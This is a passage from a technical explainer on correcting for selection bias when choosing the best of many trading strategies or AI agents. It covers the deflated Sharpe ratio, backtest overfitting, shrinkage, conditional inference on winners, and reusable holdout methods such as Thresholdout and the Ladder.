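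For example, a strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of 250 trading days each, and be the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing both figures by √250 gives a daily ratio of 0.1265 and a standard deviation across trials of 0.0316. The bracketed term is 2.53 for 100 trials, so SR₀ is 0.0316 × 2.53, or 0.0800 a day, which is 1.27 a year. If returns are normally distributed, the argument of Φ is 0.0465 × √1,249 / 1.004, or 1.64, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.95.

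With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, the deflated ratio falls to 0.92. If the researcher had tried 1,000 strategies instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 1.63 a year and the deflated ratio would fall to 0.77. The strategy's record is the same in both cases, so an investor who does not know how many strategies were tried cannot tell the two cases apart.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes N and V from a ledger of every distinct backtest in a search for trading strategies, including each round of refinement. The paper excludes strategies planted as demonstrations because their extreme ratios would distort V.

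*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, November 2026) applies the method to its whole research process. The team used language models to read company news and predict how shares in the S&P 500 would move. They fixed their analysis before unsealing the prices from January to July 2026, and logged every filter, model and strategy variant they evaluated. The log held 545 trials when they tested the planned strategies. Most of those trials had scores other than Sharpe ratios, so the team could not calculate V from them and instead used the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio estimate.

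With 139 days of returns, the threshold for the main strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio among the planned strategies was 0.024, for a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs. The threshold was arguably too high, because much of the search used earlier data and could not have produced lucky results in the sealed period. A lower threshold would not change the conclusion, because a ratio of 1.50 over 139 days is only about 1.1 standard errors above zero even without any correction.

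Dehkordi and colleagues also applied Holm's method to their five main hypotheses, which raised the smallest p-value from 0.054 to 0.27. Later exploratory work brought the number of recorded trials to 1,620. It included strategies with annual Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the data used to select them, but all of these lost money after costs in the test period.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the success rate determines the skewness and kurtosis, so the developer can use the ordinary standard error:

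Φ( (score − bar) / √(score × (1 − score)/n) )

The bar is the baseline success rate plus the standard deviation of the candidates' scores times the expected maximum. The bar for the thousand equal agents is 76.7%. A winner with a 78.0% success rate, just enough to pass Bonferroni at the 5% level, gets only 0.76 on this measure. It would need a success rate of 79.6% to reach 0.95, which would happen by luck in fewer than one in a thousand such searches.

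The deflated ratio is therefore a much stricter test than a 5% false-positive rate suggests. It requires the winner to exceed the expected best score by a margin based on the noise in a single agent's score, although the best score in a large search varies much less. Real differences between candidates also increase V, which raises the required score further. A developer who uses 0.95 as a cutoff will seldom approve a merely lucky agent but will reject many good ones.

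### Minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues turn the calculation around and ask how long a backtest must be for a given number of trials. When a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its measured annual ratio over y years has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N independent strategies is therefore expected to reach E[max]/√y by luck, where E[max] is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. Setting that equal to a chosen ratio S and solving for y gives

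minimum length in years = (E[max] / S)² < 2 ln N / S²

In the best-known example from "Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism", a researcher backtests 45 strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. The backtest must cover at least five years to keep the expected highest annualized Sharpe ratio from exceeding 1. The two-term approximation gives 2.236 as the expected maximum of 45 independent standard normal draws, and squaring it gives the required length of 5.0 years. At the same threshold, seven trials require about two years of data, and a thousand require more than ten.

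If a researcher tests 45 independent, worthless strategies on five years of data, the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is 1, but the probability that at least one strategy reaches 1 is 1 − Φ(2.236)⁴⁵, or about 44%. Raising that probability to 95% would take roughly 235 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they warn that a researcher who tries more than 45 configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find one with a ratio of 1.

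The equivalent for agents is a minimum number of tasks. If p is the success rate and d is the largest average inflation the developer will tolerate, then

minimum number of tasks = p(1 − p) (E[max] / d)²

If a developer picks the highest-scoring of a thousand independent agents, each with a true success rate of 70%, it takes about 5,500 tasks to keep the average inflation in the winner's score to two percentage points. If the agents' scores have a correlation of 0.75, about 1,400 tasks are enough. Like the backtest formula, this calculation controls only the average, so the inflation in individual searches will often exceed two points.

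### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach tests the act of selection itself. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample performance ranks below the median of all the candidates out of sample. They estimate it by repeatedly splitting the existing record, a procedure they name combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

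1. Arrange the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per strategy, and cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16.
2. Take eight of the blocks as in-sample data and the other eight as out-of-sample data. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the strategy that performs best in sample and record its rank out of sample.
4. Divide that rank, counted from the worst, by the number of strategies plus one. Call the result ω, and calculate ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the strategy ranks below the median.
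5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which this logarithm is negative.

In one example, the estimated probability of backtest overfitting was 74%. The selected strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in sample, but about 78% of them lost money out of sample. For a real investment strategy, the probability of overfitting was about 4%, and about 3% of the selections lost money out of sample. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when its probability of overfitting is above 5%.

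An agent's developer can use tasks as rows and pass-or-fail results as entries, with a rule for breaking ties. This requires no new tasks and no assumption about the distribution of scores. If the agents are independent and equally good, the method gives about 50% on average, because the agent that does best on one half of the tasks has no advantage on the other half.

The winner can still be a good agent when the result is 50%. It could be one of a thousand equally excellent agents, in which case the search added nothing but did no harm. Harvey and Liu similarly point out that the weakest of a set of genuinely profitable strategies would still look poor beside the others. Conversely, a selected strategy can reliably beat the median and still lose money.

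The estimate is also less precise than Bailey and colleagues calculate. They put the error below one percentage point because there are so many splits, but their formula treats the splits as independent, and all 12,870 reuse the same 16 blocks. The procedure tests only the final choice among finished candidates. If a language model wrote the candidates after studying failures on all the tasks, neither half of a split is a fresh test.

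### Combining several lucky results

Many investment products combine several signals, such as low debt and steady earnings growth, that each appeared to predict returns in the past. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that combining signals makes the selection problem much worse. Novy-Marx generated random signals with no predictive power, reversed any whose past returns were negative, and combined them. Five signals, each with a t-ratio of only 1, typically gave a combined t-ratio of a little over 2, enough to appear significant.

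Choosing which signals to combine adds a further bias. Taking the best k of n signals inflates the result almost as much as taking the best one of nᵏ. An equal-weighted combination of the best three of 20 signals has the same 5% significance threshold as the best of 1,250 single signals. With real share prices, that threshold is a t-ratio of almost 5. Novy-Marx argues that signals can be combined, but only after each is supported by its own evidence.

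Agent developers do something similar when they try 20 additions, such as a search tool or another round of checking, and keep the three that raised the score most. The number of additions tried then understates the number of trials. The comparison with finance is not exact, because rerunning the combined agent removes the luck of a single run. Luck in the choice of tasks remains, and it can accumulate from one addition to the next.

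### The dispute over published predictors

The largest test of these corrections has been on academic finance. Researchers have published many "factors", which are company characteristics that appear to predict share returns. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) counted at least 316 and argued that a new one should need a t-ratio above 3 instead of the usual 2. Of 296 factors published as significant, they classed 158 as false discoveries under Bonferroni and 80 under Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli at the 5% level. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 predictors and found that 65% failed to reach a t-ratio of 1.96, and that 82% failed when the threshold was raised to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing.

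Later work reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) found that about 82% of factors replicated. Chen and Zimmermann repeated the original methods and found that 98% of the predictors that were clearly significant in the original studies were significant again. In a later review, they put the false discovery rate below 10%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as replication. Hou and colleagues gave less weight to very small companies, whose shares are costly to trade, and included predictors that were not clearly significant originally. Chen and Zimmermann asked whether the published result could be reproduced as it stood. Jensen and colleagues used a Bayesian model that pools evidence across related factors and 93 countries, so a factor with a modest t-ratio can gain support from similar factors.

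The two sides also draw different conclusions from a failed test. A factor with a t-ratio of 2.5 does not meet a hurdle of 3, but it may still be real. Treating every such failure as a false discovery overstates the number of false discoveries, particularly if most of the factors researchers test are real.

Performance on new data is a more direct check. McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors and found that their returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. Investors trading on the findings probably caused the further fall. If luck had produced most of the original returns, the first fall would have been far larger than 26%. This suggests that most of the published predictors were real but overstated, although an average is weak evidence about any one of them.

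A developer can make the same check by retesting every improvement accepted over the past year on fresh tasks. If the average gain falls by a quarter, the threshold for accepting improvements was probably reasonable. If almost none of the gain remains, the developer has mostly been accepting changes that scored well by chance.

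## Shrinkage, conditional inference and fresh tests

A stricter significance threshold helps a developer decide whether a winning agent did better than luck alone would explain, but it does not show how good the agent probably is or which candidates are safe enough to release. Other statistical methods suit those questions better, and some do not need a trial count.

### Pulling scores toward the average

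A winner's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by the reliability ratio. The ratio depends on how much the candidates' true rates vary, which the developer does not know in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate that variation from the scores.

Suppose a thousand candidates average 70% on 500 tasks each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The variance is then 8.4, of which luck accounts for 4.2 (the square of the 2.05-point standard error) and true differences account for the other 4.2. Because true differences make up half the variance, the estimate of a candidate's true rate keeps half the distance between its score and the average, so a candidate that scored 78% has an estimated true rate of 74%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 2.05 points, as they would for the thousand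 equal agents, luck would account for all the variance, and every estimate would shrink to about 70%. The calculation uses the scores of the discarded candidates, so the developer has to keep them.

This version assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956 and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined as a remedy for selection bias, does not:

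expected true rate = M + e² × (d/dM) ln p(M)

Here M is the candidate's measured score, p is the density of all the candidates' scores, and e² is the variance of the noise. The noise must still follow a bell curve. Above the peak, p falls as M rises, so the derivative is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the scores follow a bell curve with variance s² + e², the derivative is −(M − mean)/(s² + e²), and the formula reduces to the reliability ratio. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* points out, the user has to estimate p but does not need to know the distribution of true values.

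Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that shrinkage usually makes corrections for multiple testing unnecessary. They prefer a hierarchical model, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and estimates both the values and the distribution. A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate, whereas a hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other. They also object to the usual null hypothesis of no difference, because two schools or two treatments are almost never exactly equal. They are concerned instead with getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size.

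Their best-known example comes from experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools.

| School | Measured gain in points | Standard error | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 |

School A's lead over school G falls from ten points to one, partly because A's result is noisier.

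Shrinkage also makes comparisons more cautious. It multiplies the difference between two estimates by the reliability ratio, but multiplies the uncertainty of that difference only by the ratio's square root. It therefore multiplies the number of standard errors separating two candidates by the square root. With a ratio of 0.19, a lead of three standard errors becomes 1.3.

Gelman and colleagues simulated the eight schools 1,000 times, giving the true effects a standard deviation of five points. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of all significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. The model shrinks estimates less when true differences are large. In a comparison of average mathematics scores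 across American states, it supported more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did.

The simulation drew the true effects from a bell curve, matching the model's assumption, but the effects in a real search may not follow one. Suppose 990 of a thousand agents have a true rate of 70% and the other ten have a true rate of 78%. The winner will score about 81%. The true rates have a variance of only 0.63, so the reliability ratio is 0.13, and shrinkage based on a bell curve gives the winner an estimated rate of 71.5%. Yet an agent that scores 81% is almost certainly one of the ten with a true rate of 78%.

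Tweedie's formula would get this right if the developer knew p exactly. In practice, the developer must estimate the slope of p at the top of the range, where there are few scores, so the prior (the assumed distribution of true rates) affects the winner's estimate more than any other. If the prior's tail is too thin, the estimate for a real breakthrough will be too low, and if it is too thick, the estimate for a lucky score will be too high.

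Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, make this objection with data on American neighbourhoods. In each of 50 areas, they picked the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families seemed to have the best prospects. Empirical Bayes with a bell-curve prior reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. In simulations, its intervals contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the area. Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction may be reasonable when nearly all true effects are close to zero, which may well describe a search of trivial variations on one prompt.

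### Conditioning on having won

Andrews and colleagues propose a method that needs no prior. If an evaluation were repeated many times with the other candidates' scores held fixed, the winner's scores in the repetitions where it wins again would follow a bell curve cut off below at the runner-up's score. The method estimates the winner's true rate as the value that would make its observed score typical of that truncated curve.

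Let x be the winner's score, r the runner-up's and σ the standard error, and suppose the scores are independent. If the winner's true rate is μ, the probability that it scores at least x, given that it scores at least r, is

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/σ)]

The corrected estimate is the μ for which this probability is one half. The 95% interval runs from the μ that gives 0.025 to the μ that gives 0.975. The formula does not include the trial count, although a larger search tends to raise r.

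For a winner that scored 78% on 500 tasks, with a standard error of 2.05 points, the ordinary 95% interval is 74.0% to 82.0%. The corrected results depend on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 74.0% | 77.9% | 73.1% to 82.0% |
| 77.0% | 75.7% | 62.3% to 81.7% |
| 77.8% | 63.6% | 0.5% to 80.1% |

In the last row, the winner solved just one more task than the runner-up, and the interval is useless. An agent with a true rate of 60% would hardly ever score above 77.8%, but when it did, it would usually do so by a tiny margin. Because the calculation conditions on the win, a narrow win does little to rule out even a very low true rate.

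The same problem appears with p-values. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) proves that if the winner's null hypothesis is true and its p-value is independent of the others, then the ratio of its p-value to the runner-up's, given that it won, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A conditional test at level α therefore rejects the null hypothesis only when the smallest p-value is less than α times the next smallest, a rule that *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also derives. At the 5% level, the winner's p-value has to be less than a twentieth of the runner-up's. Two agents with p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002 would both pass Bonferroni in a search of a thousand, but the winner would fail this test.

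Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first calculates a very wide interval that allows for every candidate at once, then applies the conditional calculation within it. This limits the width, but the 95% guarantee holds only on average over the candidates that might have won. In the neighbourhood study, conventional intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points in width, hybrid intervals 3.58 and conditional intervals 21.46.

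An earlier version of the paper, *Inference on Winners* (2019), includes an example with a near tie for first place. A charity sent 50,083 people either a standard letter or one of 36 variants offering to match their donations. The best letter raised $1.52 per person and the second best $1.51.

| Method | Estimate for the best letter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
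| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

The conditional estimate is impossible because donations cannot be negative. The hybrid estimate is also hard to believe, because the standard letter raised $0.81 and the variants averaged $0.92. Both methods use the other letters' results only to account for how the winner was selected. Shrinkage toward the average would give a more sensible estimate here, even with an imperfect prior.

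When the winner is far ahead, the conditional method changes the winner's estimate very little. An American experiment tested job training at 13 sites. The winner, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to reproduce that programme at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues found that correcting for the winner's curse changed the original estimate by at most $3, and they conclude that the programme's true effect differed at the new sites. One possible reason is that the San Jose centre had close ties with local employers.

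### A fresh test of the winner

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks. The developer has already chosen the agent, so luck on the new tasks can't have influenced the choice. The new score is therefore unbiased and has the ordinary standard error, however many candidates the search tried. A single p-value from this test needs no correction, and the developer doesn't have to estimate correlations or guess a prior.

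This holds only if the developer tests the winner alone. Giving five equally good finalists the same fresh 500-task test and reporting the best score again inflates that score, by up to 2.4 points on average. The developer can still correct for this, and the correction is much smaller for five finalists than for a thousand candidates.

Tasks held back for a fresh test can't be used to choose the winner. Suppose the developer has only 500 tasks, and the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 2.05 points. Using all 500 to choose among a thousand candidates gives a winner with a true rate of 74.7% on average. Holding back half lowers that to 73.8%, and the fresh score from those 250 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The loss can be larger: in simulations based on the job-training experiment, Andrews and colleagues found that selecting on half the data reduced the chosen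 site's benefit by over 26%.

A market has only one history, so a fresh test of a trading strategy can take decades. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, an investor needs about 25 years of returns for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the ratio is above zero. With the same error rates, it takes only about 790 new tasks to show that an agent with a true success rate of 74% scores above 70%. A developer who can get those tasks cheaply has little reason to rely on a formula instead of a fresh test.

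The protection disappears when the developer uses the result to continue the search, for example by modifying a winner that failed and trying again, because the fresh test is then part of the selection. Writing new tasks for every attempt does not fully solve this. Among 14 agents no better than the baseline, the chance that at least one passes its own fresh test at the 5% level is 51%. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore freeze the list of candidates before opening a separate pool of tasks.

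### Choosing among candidates under a risk limit

Sometimes the developer only needs to know that the winner's rate of some measured harm is below a limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a multiple-testing problem, where the null hypothesis for each candidate is that its risk exceeds the limit. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies the candidate. If the procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every certified candidate is within the limit.

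The developer can then choose any certified candidate, even on the basis of another score from the same tasks, because the guarantee covers all certified candidates at once. The guarantee does not cover that other score, which may still be inflated. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns none.

Bonferroni would work here, but fixed-sequence testing can certify more candidates. Before seeing the test data, the developer orders the candidates, usually from most to least likely to be safe. The developer then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure.

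No correction for the number of candidates is necessary. The procedure can certify a candidate that is truly over the limit only if it certifies the first such candidate in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Suppose an agent has ten settings, from asking for a person's approval before every action to never asking. The developer wants unauthorised actions in no more than 2% of tasks and tests each setting on the same 500 tasks. Each setting's p-value is the probability of getting at most the observed number of tasks with unauthorised actions if the true rate were exactly 2%.

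| Setting | Tasks with violations | p-value | Tasks completed | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | 0 | 0.00004 | 52% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0005 | 58% | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 2 | 0.003 | 63% | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 3 | 0.010 | 67% | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | 4 | 0.028 | 70% | Fail | Pass |
| 6 | 7 | 0.22 | 74% | Fail | Fail, so stop |

With ten settings, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, so the developer would have to release setting 3. Fixed-sequence testing allows setting 5, which completes more tasks. Both methods' guarantees assume that the agent will face the same kind of tasks in use as in testing.

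The procedure remains safe with a bad order, but it can stop too early. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the sequence and dividing the 5% among them. Programs from an evolutionary search have no natural order, so the developer would need separate data to create one.

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2025) extends the idea to prompts. Longer prompts tend to be more reliable but cost more to run, so the method arranges candidates in a branching graph and tests those expected to be more reliable first. It found shorter prompts than the original procedure did while controlling the false discovery rate. Controlling that rate is a weaker guarantee for someone who will release only one prompt, because that prompt may be among the false discoveries.

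The choice of p-value also matters. Farzaneh and Simeone use exp(−2n(α − R)²), where n is the number of tasks, α the limit and R the measured risk, provided R is below α. With a 2% limit and no violations in 500 tasks, this gives 0.67, compared with 0.00004 for the exact calculation in the example. The formula is adequate for limiting ordinary errors to 30%, but far too conservative for rare harms.

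### False positives and missed candidates

A stricter test also rejects more good candidates. Suppose again that ten of a thousand agents have a true rate of 78% and the rest 70%. The pass mark on 500 tasks determines the balance between the two kinds of error:

| Pass mark | Good agents found | Good agents missed | False positives expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 tasks (75.0%) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
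| 383 tasks (76.6%) | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 390 tasks (78.0%) | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.04 |

The last row is the Bonferroni threshold, which misses almost half of the good agents. It is still slightly better than the other two thresholds if a false positive is five times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 383 is better if the two errors are equally bad, and 375 is best if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, as it might be when the developer is only drawing up a shortlist.

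Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, show how to make this calculation with real returns. The investor assumes that some share of the strategies, say 10%, are truly profitable. The method resamples the data, picks out the top 10% of strategies, sets their average returns to the values in that resample, and sets the others' to zero. It then resamples the adjusted data many times, applies the test the investor plans to use, and counts how often the test accepts a worthless strategy or misses a profitable one. The investor can then choose a threshold based on the relative costs of the two errors.

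Harvey and Liu used this to examine a well-known test of whether any mutual fund managers have skill. Even when a substantial fraction of funds outperformed by a large margin, the test would often fail to detect any skill. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether good managers exist. The same is true when a developer corrects for a thousand candidates on 500 tasks and finds no improvement.

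The assumed share of good strategies is a subjective choice, much like a Bayesian prior. Harvey and Liu suggest using past experience and the data to narrow it down, and checking how the error rates change across a range of values.

### Matching the method to the decision

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score predicted the winner's performance well. When they were similar, cross-fitting was the least biased method. Cross-fitting selects on one part of the data and evaluates on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

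A developer who wants to publish a score should test only the winner on fresh tasks and report that result. If there are no fresh tasks, a shrunken estimate is usually the best single figure, provided the developer has kept all the candidates' scores and states the assumed prior. The hybrid interval is a useful check on that estimate, especially if the winner is well ahead of the other candidates.

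Ranking is different because only the order matters. Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest uncorrected score worked best for minimising regret, the difference in true performance between the best option and the chosen one. Ordinary shrinkage leaves the order unchanged if every candidate attempted the same number of tasks, but can change it if the numbers differ. Suppose true rates average 70% with a standard deviation of two points. A candidate that scored 78% on 100 tasks has an estimated true rate of 71.3%, while one that scored 76% on 1,000 tasks has an estimate of 73.9% and should rank higher.

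A developer deciding whether to release an agent should set a limit on harm before comparing success rates. Learn-then-test with family-wise error rate control suits this decision if the harm is frequent enough to measure. The developer can then compare the chosen agent with the one already in use in a fresh test. That test needs enough tasks to detect a worthwhile improvement, because a noisy corrected estimate can lead a decision-maker to reject a better option, as Berman and colleagues warn. If no candidate meets the limit on harm, the developer should not release any of them.

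## Counting the trials when the search adapts

A developer who rejects every candidate will usually train more and test again, and each attempt adds to the trial count. Most of the corrections above depend on that count, which is hard to know because some attempts go unreported and near-duplicate candidates inflate it. When a search learns from its own scores, even a complete count can understate how much luck contributed to the result.

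### Near-duplicate candidates

Language-model agents tend to propose variations on what they have already tried. In a typical full-length search for trading strategies by Gençay, 42% to 69% of the candidates had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier candidate.

The effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent candidates that would produce as much selection luck, allows for this. A developer of agents can estimate it by resampling, much as in White's Reality Check:

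1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per task and one column per candidate.
2. Draw tasks at random with replacement, recalculate every candidate's score on those tasks, and record the largest amount by which any candidate exceeds its own original score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the recorded amounts, and divide by the standard error of a single score.
4. Find the number of independent candidates whose expected maximum equals the result.

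For the thousand equal agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the third step gives about 1.62, the expected maximum for 12 independent candidates.

Two quicker formulas need only the correlations. The Kish formula uses the mean correlation between pairs, ρ̄:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

The other approach uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the candidates' variation lies in each of several independent directions. A common version divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. The quick formulas can disagree badly with the resampled estimate:

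| Search of 1,000 candidates | Kish | Eigenvalues | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, each copied 100 times | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 12 |

All three methods work for exact copies. The quick formulas fail in the second search because they treat luck shared by all candidates as a loss of variety, although shared luck doesn't affect which agent wins.

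An evaluator can also discount for correlation twice. Luck that all candidates share equally narrows the spread of their scores, and the deflated Sharpe ratio uses that spread to set its threshold. The measured spread therefore already accounts for the correlation, so the calculation for the second search should use the full count of 1,000.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Researchers often drop an idea after a glance at the results and never record it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with Freedman's paradox. A researcher who wants to explain blood pressure by diet keeps only the foods that correlate with blood pressure, then runs a standard significance test on them. The test doesn't account for the foods the researcher discarded, or for the analyses the researcher would have run if the data had looked different, which Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking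 paths.

Undercounting the trials distorts some corrections more than others. If a developer tried 1,000 equally good agents but reported 100, the expected best score would appear to be 75.1% instead of 76.6%, while the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value would be too small by a factor of ten. An outsider who suspects unreported attempts can multiply the stated count by ten and check whether the result still holds.

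### Searches that learn from their scores

If the developer lists all the candidates before seeing any scores, the trial count is the length of the list. In an adaptive search, each candidate depends on earlier scores. After 20 yes-or-no answers about the scores, the search could have reached any of 2²⁰, or about a million, candidates, although it tried only about 20.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on the probability of a misleading test result when the search adapts. Suppose this probability is at most β for any candidate fixed in advance. If all the information the search has received from the test set fits in k bits, the probability for the next candidate is at most 2ᵏβ. Recording a score out of 500 takes about nine bits, so the bound soon becomes useless as scores accumulate.

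The bound describes the worst case, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple attack that suggests the worry is real. In a machine learning competition, contestants submit answers to questions, and the organiser tells them only what share they got right. Suppose there are 500 yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that scored above half, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The best of the 1,000 sets would score about 57% on average. The majority vote would score about 79% on these questions but 50% on new ones.

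The vote is only the 1,001st trial, so it would count as a discovery under a correction for 1,001 independent trials. With n questions and k submissions, inflation grows roughly as √(ln k / n) under ordinary selection, but as √(k/n) under the attack.

This can happen without any cheating. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst split the records into a training set and a holdout set, which is data kept back for testing. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The holdout set could no longer test the classifier because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

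### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to let an algorithm control access to the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely, but their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers every question about the holdout set as follows:

1. It calculates the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
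3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose candidate does equally well on both sets therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set. When the scores differ, the noise protects the holdout set by providing differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much effect on the answers. Differential privacy was first developed for databases of personal records. Here the records are tasks, and a candidate can't fit the quirks of particular tasks if the answers hardly depend on any one of them.

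The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of times the analyst overfits can grow only roughly as the square of that size, a limit *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. In the simulated example, Thresholdout correctly estimated that the classifier was worthless, to within its four-point threshold. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

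### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for leaderboards, where only the best score matters. It compares each new submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a fixed step, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. A contestant who makes a small change therefore can't tell whether it helped slightly or did harm.

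This works because the score can rise only a limited number of times. With steps of five percentage points, it can rise at most about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are, so the search has far fewer possible histories to exploit. Another version doesn't require choosing a step size. In that version, a new score must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the paired difference.

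Blum and Hardt tested that version on the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels. The usual leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, but that competition had little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest that reused test sets sometimes do little harm because contestants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

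The formal guarantees require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants scores accurate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, over a search of 1,000 candidates. By a standard bound, giving every candidate its own fresh test would take about 530,000 tasks. The Ladder's theorem requires about 43,000 for the final best score alone. Thresholdout's requires about 17 million, far more than fresh tests would, even if the budget allows for only ten cases of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones.

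Both methods also assume that the search learns about the protected tasks only through the algorithm. This assumption fails if a developer reads transcripts of an agent's failures on those tasks, or lets a language model read them to rewrite a prompt, because transcripts contain far more information than a score. Parallel searches weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Running several branches of one agent search, each with its own Ladder on the same tasks, would increase the data needed in the same way.

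### A bar that rises with the search

Corrections in finance usually come after the search has ended. Gençay instead put the deflated Sharpe ratio's bar inside the loop, so that the acceptance threshold depends on the trials so far. After N trials whose Sharpe ratios have a variance of V, the bar is

B = √V × K(N)

where K(N) is the two-term approximation to the expected maximum. A strategy has to beat both the previous best and the bar, and the winner must also clear the final bar when the search ends. If it doesn't, the search reports "no certifiable discovery".

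The bar is meant to rise as the search goes on, but mediocre candidates can lower it. Suppose the search adds a candidate whose score exactly equals the average. The sum of squared deviations doesn't change, but the sample variance now divides it by N instead of N − 1. The standard deviation therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). Since K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), it rises by a fraction of only 1/(2N ln N). The net proportional change in the bar is

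−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

which is negative whenever N is greater than e, or about 2.7. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

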